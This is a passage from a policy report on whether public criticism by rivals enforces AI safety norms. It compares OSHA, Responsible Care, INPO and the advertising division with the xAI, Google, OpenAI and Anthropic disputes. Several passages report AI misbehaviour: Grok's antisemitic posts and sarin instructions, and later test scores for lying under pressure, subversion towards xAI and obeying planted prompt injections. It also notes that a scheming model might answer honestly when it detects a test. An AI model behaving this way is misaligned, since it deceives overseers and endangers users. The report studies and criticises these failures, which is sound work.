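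Johnson found that after a press release, managers improved at least as much on other hazards as on the ones it named. This counts against one version of the idea that the press releases simply reminded managers that OSHA existed, because managers who thought OSHA was cracking down on particular hazards should have fixed the named ones first. The effect also appeared only where trade unions were strong. The likely reason, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. Places with strong unions differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison around the threshold. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

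Most AI researchers don't have strong unions, but the best of them have a lot of bargaining power. There are also so few leading developers that when one gets into trouble, all the others see it. In the earlier inequality, a public accusation against one developer can raise every other developer's estimate of p, the chance that someone will notice and criticise a breach. In the made-up example, a developer broke the norm when p was 0.4 and complied when it was 0.8, so a public accusation against a rival could be enough to change its decision.

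Criticism could therefore work even if the target never changes, and anyone who watched only the target would miss the effect. But bystanders who see a developer ignore an accusation without consequence may lower their estimate of s, the share of the audience that acts. OSHA had already inspected and fined its targets by the time their neighbours read about them, so no neighbour could conclude that the targets had gone unpunished.

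According to Insurance Journal, the Trump administration ended the press-release policy in 2017. Publicity costs a regulator very little, but the regulator can stop using it whenever it chooses.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change resembles the AI industry's voluntary commitments more closely than any of these schemes does. Each country writes its own pledge to limit emissions, much as each developer writes its own frontier safety policy. Countries must report on their progress but face no penalty for missing their targets, so the agreement relies largely on governments and the public to criticise those that fall short.

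Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this arrangement in a game played for money. Group members had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a loss for everyone. They set a group target, pledged individual amounts and then decided what to give. In some groups, members also reviewed one another's efforts. The review led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but made little difference to what they contributed.

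If developers respond in the same way, criticism from rivals will produce stricter-sounding policies and few new safeguards. However, the players in the game were strangers, with no voters, staff or customers who could hold them to their promises after the session ended.

Tingley and Tomz (2022) studied one of those missing audiences in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. In survey experiments, they told some Americans that foreign countries had criticised the United States over its climate commitments. The criticism increased support for keeping those commitments. It raised support more when the criticised country had partly complied than when it had done nothing or had fully complied. The government could weaken the effect by defending itself.

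Criticism from allies was not significantly more persuasive than criticism from adversaries, whereas in the UN's human rights reviews, governments accepted more recommendations from their allies. Members of the public may care less than diplomats about who is speaking. But Democrats were far more receptive than Republicans. Like the countries that bought less from human rights abusers, people reacted mainly if they already shared the norm.

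Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on climate diplomacy and science for *Naming and Shaming as a Strategy for Enforcing the Paris Agreement*, and the experts expected a similar pattern among countries. They thought shaming would work best in countries with good political institutions, a worried public and ambitious, credible pledges. These are forecasts, not results, but they are discouraging because such countries probably need shaming least. If the same holds for AI, criticism from rivals could push a developer with a decent safety record to improve faster, but would have little effect on a developer with no interest in having such a record.

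### What a rival can't easily supply

The schemes that worked on companies measured something specific, and a government body with no product to sell published the results. PROPER and the US inventory also let people compare companies. In most cases, the same government could inspect the companies or take them to court.

British Columbia tried publicity with and without a clear standard, and the results strongly support having one. Plants responded when the ministry said they had broken their permits, but mostly ignored the vaguer label. AI developers have no comparably clear standard for judging the tests in a rival's system card, because each developer chooses its own tests and runs them differently. Setting one would be hard. Cohen notes that researchers found it nearly impossible to build broad measures of environmental performance across companies and industries, even though people can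 weigh chemicals.

Comparable data matter partly because they show who is doing well. PROPER graded clean factories as well as dirty ones, so managers could see that other factories had managed to obey the law. An AI developer chooses which rivals to criticise and may never mention another with the same fault. The audience can therefore learn as little from its silence about a rival as from a company's absence from British Columbia's list.

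It's harder to say how much a neutral publisher matters, because none of these studies of companies tested a competitor in that role. The publisher doesn't have to be a government. Lanoie and colleagues describe research on the Council on Economic Priorities, an independent group that rated companies in the paper, power, steel and oil industries in the early 1970s. Share prices fell after the ratings came out, and serious polluters lost more than companies with better ratings. But the Council didn't compete with the companies it rated, so readers had no reason to suspect that it wanted their business.

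The regulator's power to punish may matter less than its power to investigate. Indonesia's agency enforced the law so poorly that 65% of the factories in the table were breaking it when PROPER began, and publicity still worked. But the agency could take its own readings at the factory, and OSHA could send an inspector. A rival developer has only what the target chooses to publish, unless a disclosure law forces the target to publish more.

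Rivals do have the advantage of speed. Cohen reports that the EPA took up to 18 months to release its pollution data, and much of it was out of date by then. A rival's researcher can read a system card on the day it appears and explain what is missing while customers are still deciding whether to use the model.

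## How chemical, nuclear and advertising firms police their rivals

Competitors in three American industries police each other through formal systems. Chemical companies wrote a joint code of conduct, nuclear operators inspect and rank one another's plants, and advertisers challenge rivals' claims before a private tribunal. The chemical code seems to have achieved little in its early years, but the other two systems have often changed what companies do.

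### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

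The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the most prominent US trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Its roughly 180 member companies had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing their waste but could choose by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

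Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the first decade, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied mainly on embarrassment, since executives could find out at its meetings which companies were falling behind.

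King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by using the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly. In a stricter analysis, which relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period, the difference in improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them down.

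The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After Responsible Care began, the average non-member's yearly reduction grew by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's grew by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that hadn't joined.

One explanation for the programme's poor results is free-riding. A company that joined benefited from the programme's reputation whether or not it did the work, because outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. Dirty companies therefore had the most to gain from joining and little reason to spend money on improving afterwards. After an accident, a company could even cite its membership as proof that it had been careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers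 from one company's failure, which weakens each company's reason to prevent it. AI developers that sign the same pledge could also use it to appear careful without improving their practices.

The inventory relies on self-reported figures, so members would look worse than they were if they reported more honestly than non-members. The codes also covered accidents, which the study didn't measure.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, according to a federal report he cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. If that is right, a published study helped bring about improvements that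 years of private embarrassment had not.

King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether outside verification reduced pollution. Verification makes it harder for a company to invent progress, but an auditor who checks only that the company has a management system could miss rising emissions. Likewise, the auditors that AI developers must hire under the White House Accord could miss safety controls that don't work if they check only that the controls exist.

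### Nuclear operators and their private ranking

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include people who work at other companies' plants. The teams visit each plant every couple of years, watch the operators at work and grade the plant. INPO gives the results to the plant's owner but not to the public.

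INPO also holds a yearly conference for the industry's senior executives. In a closed session, it shows the chief executives a ranking of the best and worst performers, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. This audience is tiny, but nearly everyone in it understands the criticism and has a reason to care. In the earlier inequality, s (the share of the audience that acts) could be close to 100%, compared with about 2% among ChatGPT's users during the boycott.

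*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) calls the nuclear industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors must also help pay. The operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so running a plant badly can raise its owner's premiums even if there has been no accident.

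Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but there were many more of them. Suppose an improvement costs a company 10 and raises the value of the whole industry's reputation by 40. If 180 companies share the benefit equally, each gains about 0.2, so none will pay for the improvement without outside pressure. If only three companies share it, each gains about 13, which is more than the improvement costs, so a company would make it out of self-interest.

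King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, mention two other advantages of nuclear operators. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a company could help another run its plant better without losing customers. INPO also had the backing of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down.

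INPO may be effective partly because it so rarely passes its criticisms to the regulator. If it passed on every one, plant staff would have more reason to hide problems from its inspectors.

But private pressure can fail for years. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. In 1985, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. Neighbours who didn't know about INPO's findings couldn't add to the pressure during those two years.

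It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator belongs to it, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

### Challenging a rival's advertisement

The American advertising industry founded the National Advertising Division in 1971, when it faced calls for government regulation. The division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews whether national advertising is truthful. Anyone can file a complaint, but most come from competitors.

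A company that objects to a rival's claim pays a fee and sends the division a letter explaining why the claim is misleading, with any evidence it has. The advertiser then has to show that the claim is true, which makes the division attractive to companies that want to stop a competitor's advertisement, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). Simple cases take 20 business days, while those that depend on several expert reports take much longer.

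BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025) sets out the rules for challenging a competitor's advertising before the National Advertising Division. The advertiser must be able to see all of the challenger's evidence. It can keep its own trade secrets from the challenger, but it must show them to the division and give the challenger a summary. The division may drop a case if either side publicises it, and neither side may use the decision in its advertising. The division publishes a decision that names both companies and explains its reasons.

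AI developers have no comparable way to settle a dispute about a safety test. If a developer won't publish a test because the details could help attackers, it could still show the test to a neutral reviewer, and its rivals would see a summary.

According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases the division closed in 2025. The division accepted the advertising in full in only five of those 106. In 60, the advertiser had to change or drop at least some of its claims. Another 19 closed after a check that the advertiser had complied with an earlier decision, 12 closed for administrative reasons, and the division referred ten to the government. Companies have little reason to pay for a challenge they expect to lose, so these figures don't show that most advertising is misleading.

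Most advertisers follow the recommendations of the National Advertising Division (NAD). The division put compliance at more than 90% in NutraIngredients-USA's *‘Impactful meaningful self-regulation’* (2016), and *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*, an article by the law firm Olshan, gives a reported rate of 97%. Both figures measure whether companies changed an advertisement after losing a case, not whether they became more truthful in general.

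T-Mobile's record suggests that the National Advertising Division's decisions don't deter some companies from making misleading claims. Its competitor AT&T (2025) counted at least 16 decisions against T-Mobile's marketing in four years. The division can't fine anyone, so a company that drops a misleading claim still keeps the customers it has won. A developer that publishes its system card only after a complaint similarly benefits from the delay.

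### What a referral adds

If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow a decision, the division announces this and refers the case to a regulator, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A staff lawyer at BBB National Programs counted 15 of the 19 referrals that the FTC closed in 2017 and 2018 as resolved. Four advertisers had gone back to the division and nine had changed or dropped their claims. In the other two cases, the FTC had investigated and taken no further action, so 13 of the 19 is a fairer measure of success. The equivalent figure for 2015 and 2016 was 14 out of 19.

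A referral can be costly for the advertiser. In 2013 the division referred Coorga Nutraceuticals to the FTC over its claims to eliminate grey hair. The FTC sued, and in 2016 the defendants agreed to pay $391,335.

The threat may have weakened. The lawyer Jennifer Adams said in NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026) that the FTC's inaction on referrals was affecting companies' decisions about whether to take part. The division has started to refer cases to state attorneys general and to the platforms that carry the advertisements. It did both when the prediction market Kalshi refused to take part in an inquiry into its use of influencers, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026). A platform can remove an advertisement quickly, without proving anything in court.

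The system also depends on competitors not using its decisions as publicity. In October 2025, AT&T launched a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson held up a mock tabloid with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged For Deceptive Ads". The division told AT&T to withdraw the commercial, and AT&T sued for the right to keep showing it. The division later accepted that the commercial broke none of its rules, and AT&T dropped the suit, according to MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*.

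While AT&T's lawsuit was pending, T-Mobile declined to go before the division to defend its claims about the capacity of its 5G network. It cited the lawsuit, but said it still strongly supported the system. BBB National Programs referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. T-Mobile may simply have expected to lose, but companies have less reason to cooperate with a private tribunal if a competitor can use the results in a commercial.

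### Suing under the Lanham Act

A company can also take a competitor to federal court under the Lanham Act, the US law on trademarks and false advertising. It has to prove that the competitor's advertising contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it harmed the company's sales or reputation. The court can order the competitor to stop making the claim, pay damages, and sometimes hand over its profits. Consumers can't sue under this part of the Act, so its enforcement depends mainly on competitors.

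A lawsuit costs far more than a challenge before the division, and the accuser has to prove its case. But a court can force the accused company to hand over internal documents, which the division can't do. An AI developer that suspected a rival of advertising false safety results could get much better evidence by suing than by reading the rival's system card.

Both routes cover only what companies say. A competitor might well have a case against a developer that falsely advertises that its model passed a test for biological-weapons risk, but probably not against one that never ran the test and says nothing about it. A competitor that sued would also have to show that it lost business, which would be difficult if customers choose models mainly for their abilities.

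The division has already reviewed claims about AI products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence. In one case, it told the advertiser to change a claim about productivity because the supporting study measured only how productive people felt. A safety claim could be much harder to review, and the division may turn away complaints that are too technical for it to analyse properly.

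### The three systems compared

| | Chemicals (Responsible Care in the 1990s) | Nuclear power (INPO) | Advertising (the division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Each company judges itself | INPO's staff and people from other plants | Staff of an independent non-profit |
| What does the public see? | Who belongs, but not how well they comply | Very little | The decision and the names of both companies |
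| What can happen to a company that refuses? | Expulsion, which the association never used | The NRC can inspect the plant and shut it down | The FTC or a state can investigate |
| Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Yes | Yes, and they may have to help pay | It mostly hurts direct competitors |

In the two more successful systems, someone outside the company judged its conduct, and a government agency dealt with companies that refused to cooperate. King and Lenox similarly conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Publicity doesn't explain which systems worked, since INPO keeps its results private. Three industries are too few to prove that outside judgment and government backing made the difference, and the industries differ in many other ways.

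Advertising also avoids much of the free-rider problem. A misleading claim about a phone network takes customers from particular competitors, so each of them has a reason to complain. In the chemical industry, the harm from a careless company was spread over everyone, so no single competitor had much to gain from confronting it. Most breaches of AI safety norms resemble the chemical case. If a developer skips a test for biological-weapons risk, its competitors lose little unless there is an accident.

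### What AI developers share with these industries

Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. AI developers now have the same motive to adopt such codes. Like nuclear power, AI also has only a few leading companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them.

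But AI developers don't always suffer when a rival gets into trouble. Claude's downloads rose when people boycotted ChatGPT in early 2026, whereas no nuclear operator won customers because of Three Mile Island. A catastrophic accident might hurt every developer, but competitors can gain from a smaller scandal, so they have less reason to help each other avoid one. AI developers also compete much harder than nuclear operators did, and no US agency can shut them down the way the NRC can shut down nuclear plants.

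The developers' closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by mid-2025, but xAI had not. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's release, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions include no inspections, no ranking and no penalty for a member that later lowers its standards.

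The Frontier Model Forum mainly helps its members share information. Under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025, they tell each other about ways to get past a model's safeguards, about attackers, and about dangerous abilities that models are developing. Its *Progress Update* says this has helped companies make their models safer, but gives no figures. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, which was clearly in their commercial interest.

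In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that sharing information and reporting incidents serve different purposes, and that a system that confuses them could end up "too narrow to enable meaningful oversight". There is good reason to separate them, because a developer would probably stop telling rivals about its weaknesses if it expected them to publicise what they heard. But the separation also means that the people who learn most about a competitor's problems through the Forum can't use that information to criticise it publicly.

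Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could go further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working together on standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

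That last feature would make it very different from FINRA. Most American brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. An AI developer could presumably refuse to join the new authority, or leave after a bad review. Unless its founders add inspections and find someone to enforce its decisions, the authority could easily repeat the early history of Responsible Care. Some developers already host embedded evaluators, who could do the work of INPO's inspectors, but each developer arranges this for itself.

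### Antitrust limits on joint punishment

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, so developers can't simply agree to punish a rival. King and Lenox give this law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. If five developers agreed not to sell computing power to a sixth until it published its system cards, the sixth could sue them for an illegal boycott.

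Firms that police their rivals may break antitrust law even when their intentions are good. In the 1930s, American dress designers set up a guild to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs. The guild inspected shops, ran its own tribunals, and organised a boycott of retailers that sold copies. It argued that copying was wrong in itself, but the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Court later rejected a defence based on safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to dangerous buildings.

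An agreement to delay powerful models could run into the same antitrust objection, since it would limit what customers can buy. Courts have often allowed competitors to set technical standards together. But developers can't be sure which safety agreements a court would accept, so a cautious lawyer may advise against all of them.

The government could reduce that uncertainty. In February 2026, the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, asked them to create clear exemptions for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Exemptions for sharing information would be fairly easy to justify, but an exemption for joint penalties would be riskier because established developers could use it to keep out a newcomer.

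A developer that publicly criticizes a rival on its own avoids most of this difficulty, because it hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. It can also report the rival to a regulator, as INPO and the advertising division do when their own pressure fails.

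## What happened after AI developers were criticised

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, and xAI published one six weeks after the release. The researchers had no tribunal to appeal to and no power of inspection. Their criticism may have contributed to xAI's decision, but the company had several other reasons to publish, and its models' safeguards improved much less consistently than its documentation.

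### Grok 4 and the missing card

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of the chatbot had posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". In an hour-long demonstration, Musk described the new model as "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", and nobody mentioned the previous day's posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). The first person to point out the missing card may well have been an outsider. The software blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted it on 10 July.

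xAI had promised less than its critics' employers had, because it hadn't signed the White House commitments. But at Seoul in 2024 it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and to be open about its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out. A system card is the usual way to do both, so xAI was breaking a custom and arguably a promise.

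In a series of posts on X, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #125*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He began by saying that he was somewhat reluctant to criticise a competitor and that "it's not about competition". He complained that xAI had released no information about tests for dangerous abilities. According to Barak, the company's model gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and a new "companion mode" worsened the problem of emotional dependence on chatbots. He wanted developers to test their models, publish the results, research ways to reduce the risks and keep monitoring models after release.

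Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Neither researcher set a deadline or threatened consequences.

Marks also conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" with safety evaluations, but argued that they at least did some testing before release and documented it (Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*). This made the criticism look less partisan, although Google and OpenAI also compete with Marks's employer. In the posts that Mowshowitz, Nolan and Al-Sibai quote, neither researcher admitted a lapse by their own employer. Barak listed OpenAI among the developers that "at the very least" publish a card with some evaluations, but OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one three months earlier, which xAI could easily have pointed out.

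xAI said nothing about the card, even when Nolan asked whether one existed or would ever come out. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Marks had implied that xAI did no such testing. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, partly because xAI hadn't published a card.

xAI reacted very differently to the problems that users could see. It apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts. When people noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering, xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. Ordinary users could reproduce these failures and share screenshots, whereas few would have read a system card.

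### The first card and framework

On 20 August, 42 days after the launch, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and a Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), its version of a frontier safety policy. The framework was overdue, because xAI had released a draft in February and promised an update within three months.

The card covered some of the critics' questions. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 got 60% to 71% of the questions right on a practical virology test, compared with 22% for human experts. xAI said that it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the model now answered at most 1% of the harmful requests in the company's own test set.

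These results support the critics' complaint. If xAI already had the virology scores in July, it released a model with expert-level knowledge of dangerous biology and didn't tell the public. If it got them later, it tested too late. The card doesn't give the test dates, so it doesn't show which happened.

The low rate of harmful answers also applies to a version of Grok 4 that xAI had patched since its launch. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project to track developers' safety practices, reports in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the model had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. After xAI published the card, AI Lab Watch found that the model would still describe how to make the nerve agent sarin. The model began to refuse soon afterwards, but xAI didn't explain what had prompted the change.

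AI Lab Watch concluded that xAI's framework "effects very little risk reduction". One of its main objections was that xAI would consider a model honest enough to deploy if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. The test puts a model under pressure to lie and compares its answer with what it says when asked neutrally. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, so it passed.

AI Lab Watch argued that 50% was far too high and that the test was the wrong one. The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions encourage lying. A model that secretly pursued its own goals might recognise that it was being tested and answer honestly. The framework also left out the February draft's thresholds for dangerous abilities.

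xAI claimed that its security would stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It gave no evidence, and AI Lab Watch thought the claim implausible. The following week, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

Within two days, xAI made the card less informative by removing a passage about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had found a plausible risk that Grok 4 without safeguards could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, and considered this risk similar to that from other leading models. AI Lab Watch noticed the removal, which xAI had made without announcing it or updating the date on the card.

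### What xAI did with its later models

xAI soon broke its new framework. It released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the framework's terms, according to company documents described by Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch spotted the breach, and Stein-Perlman accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". Even a weak framework had some value here, because critics could now compare xAI's conduct with a rule that the company had written itself.

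xAI continued to publish model cards, releasing the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covered more than the first card had. Outside evaluators had tested an early version of the model for deception and for its willingness to answer harmful requests, though xAI neither named them nor reported what they found. xAI also ran an automated search for bad behaviour with a tool it had built on Anthropic's Petri, less than a year after an Anthropic researcher had called its practices reckless.

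The results were mixed. Lower figures are better in every row:

| What xAI measured | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy | 58% | 19% |
| Subversive behaviour towards xAI in staged scenarios | 12% | 4% |
| Carries out openly malicious tasks as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Obeys hostile instructions planted in its tools or data (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
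| Cooperates with misuse when its system prompt encourages it | 16% | 32% |

The AgentHarm and AgentDojo figures may exaggerate the decline, because xAI tested Grok 4 with protective instructions in place and didn't say whether it had done the same for Grok 4.20. But in the new card, xAI printed Grok 4's scores beside the new model's for the other four measures and not for these two, so readers had to find the old card to make the comparison.

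xAI gave the later model card for Grok 4.5 a different emphasis, writing that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities so that readers would know where it was most useful. A developer could keep publishing documents called model cards while gradually turning them into marketing material.

### Why xAI may have published

Rivals' criticism was only one of the pressures on xAI in the summer of 2025. Journalists were already covering Grok because of the antisemitic posts, and they gave Barak and Marks a much larger audience. The effects of the criticism and the press coverage are hard to separate, since the researchers gave reporters a story about safety testing and the reporters made the criticism harder for xAI to ignore. xAI had also promised to update its framework and was late doing so, and it would have needed to keep that promise even if no rival had said anything.

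The European Union gave xAI a more concrete reason to act. On 10 July, the day after Grok 4's launch, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet legal duties that would begin on 2 August (AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). On 31 July, xAI announced that it would sign the code's chapter on safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), but it complained that other parts of the EU's rules were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

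xAI published the card 18 days after the duties began, and noted in it that the versions of Grok 4 it had tested were available to customers "including in the EU". The delay doesn't count against this explanation, because the European Commission accepted in its *General FAQ* that signatories might need time to carry out the code's measures.

Business customers may have mattered too. When Microsoft offered Grok 4 through its cloud service, it warned that it had found the model "less aligned" in its own evaluations than others it sold there, and it referred customers to xAI's model card (Microsoft's *Grok 4*). Google began offering Grok 4.20 on 14 April 2026, a week after that model's card came out (Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*). Cloud companies can show a model card to cautious customers, though neither company is known to have insisted on one.

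Within days of launching Grok 4, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review of the model, notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had similar deals, so the missing system card doesn't seem to have put xAI at any disadvantage with the department.

California's disclosure law explains the August documents less well, because the governor didn't sign it until late September. It explains the replacement framework much better, which xAI (2025) dated 31 December, the day before the law took effect, and described as complying with the law. When xAI (2026) revised the framework again the following June, it adopted terms from the EU's code.

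If criticism caused any of this, it most likely prompted the first card and framework. By September, the embarrassment of July had faded, yet xAI kept publishing cards. Continuing legal duties and repeat customers explain this better than a week of posts on X. xAI may also have continued because each new card takes less work once a company has built its tests and a template. In that case, a single episode of criticism could have lasting effects.

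The EU's rules would probably have led xAI to produce some kind of safety document in 2025 even if Barak and Marks had said nothing. Their criticism may have affected how soon the document appeared, how much it contained, or whether xAI signed the code's safety chapter. The public record doesn't establish whether it did, because the card doesn't mention the criticism and all of these pressures arrived within a few weeks of each other. xAI didn't respond quickly to the criticism, leaving the card unpublished for about a month after the complaints while it fixed other embarrassing problems within days.

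The criticism may also have influenced developers who weren't its target, as OSHA's press releases influenced neighbouring workplaces. Nobody seems to have measured whether other companies published their cards more promptly after July 2025.

### Google's and OpenAI's missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a model card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Google's delay was arguably the more serious breach of the White House commitments, since OpenAI could claim that the commitments didn't cover GPT-4.1.

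Nolan reported that Google and OpenAI had both faced scrutiny over their safety reporting in the months before Grok 4. The clearest comment from a rival's employee is Marks's remark that they "have issues", but Marks said this mainly to show that xAI was worse. Other rivals may have complained at the time, but Nolan and Al-Sibai don't mention any. In both cases, the demand was that the company publish the card when it released the model. Google eventually published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI didn't publish a separate card for GPT-4.1.

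Google's publication of the model card is weak evidence that criticism works. The company had signed a pledge to report on its models and had published model cards before, so it may always have intended to publish this one. If Marks was right that Google had already done some testing, publishing the card also took little extra work. The publication does not show whether Google tested the model any more carefully.

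Marks and Barak were much harsher on xAI than on Google or OpenAI. Marks said this was because Google and OpenAI had at least tested their models and documented something. That distinction is reasonable, although outsiders could not check it for a model without a card. xAI was also an easier target because it was a newer company, had an embarrassing scandal that week, and had broken a norm that Anthropic mostly kept. An OpenAI researcher who attacked Google over a late card would have invited questions about GPT-4.1.

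OpenAI faced a more serious accusation in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken California's new AI safety law and its own safety commitments by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. The accuser was again an outsider, but this time it could appeal to a law, which has more force than custom.

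### Anthropic's promise to pause

In earlier versions of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to stop developing more dangerous models if it couldn't make them safe enough, even if its competitors carried on. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0, under which it would only consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

The criticism came from reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Anthropic hadn't restored the pledge as of 3 June 2026, when the index's evidence ended.

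It is unclear whether any rival objected publicly. The three rivals best placed to notice had little standing to complain. According to the institute, OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitment to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. This looks like the standoff in which two offenders keep quiet, but with four companies.

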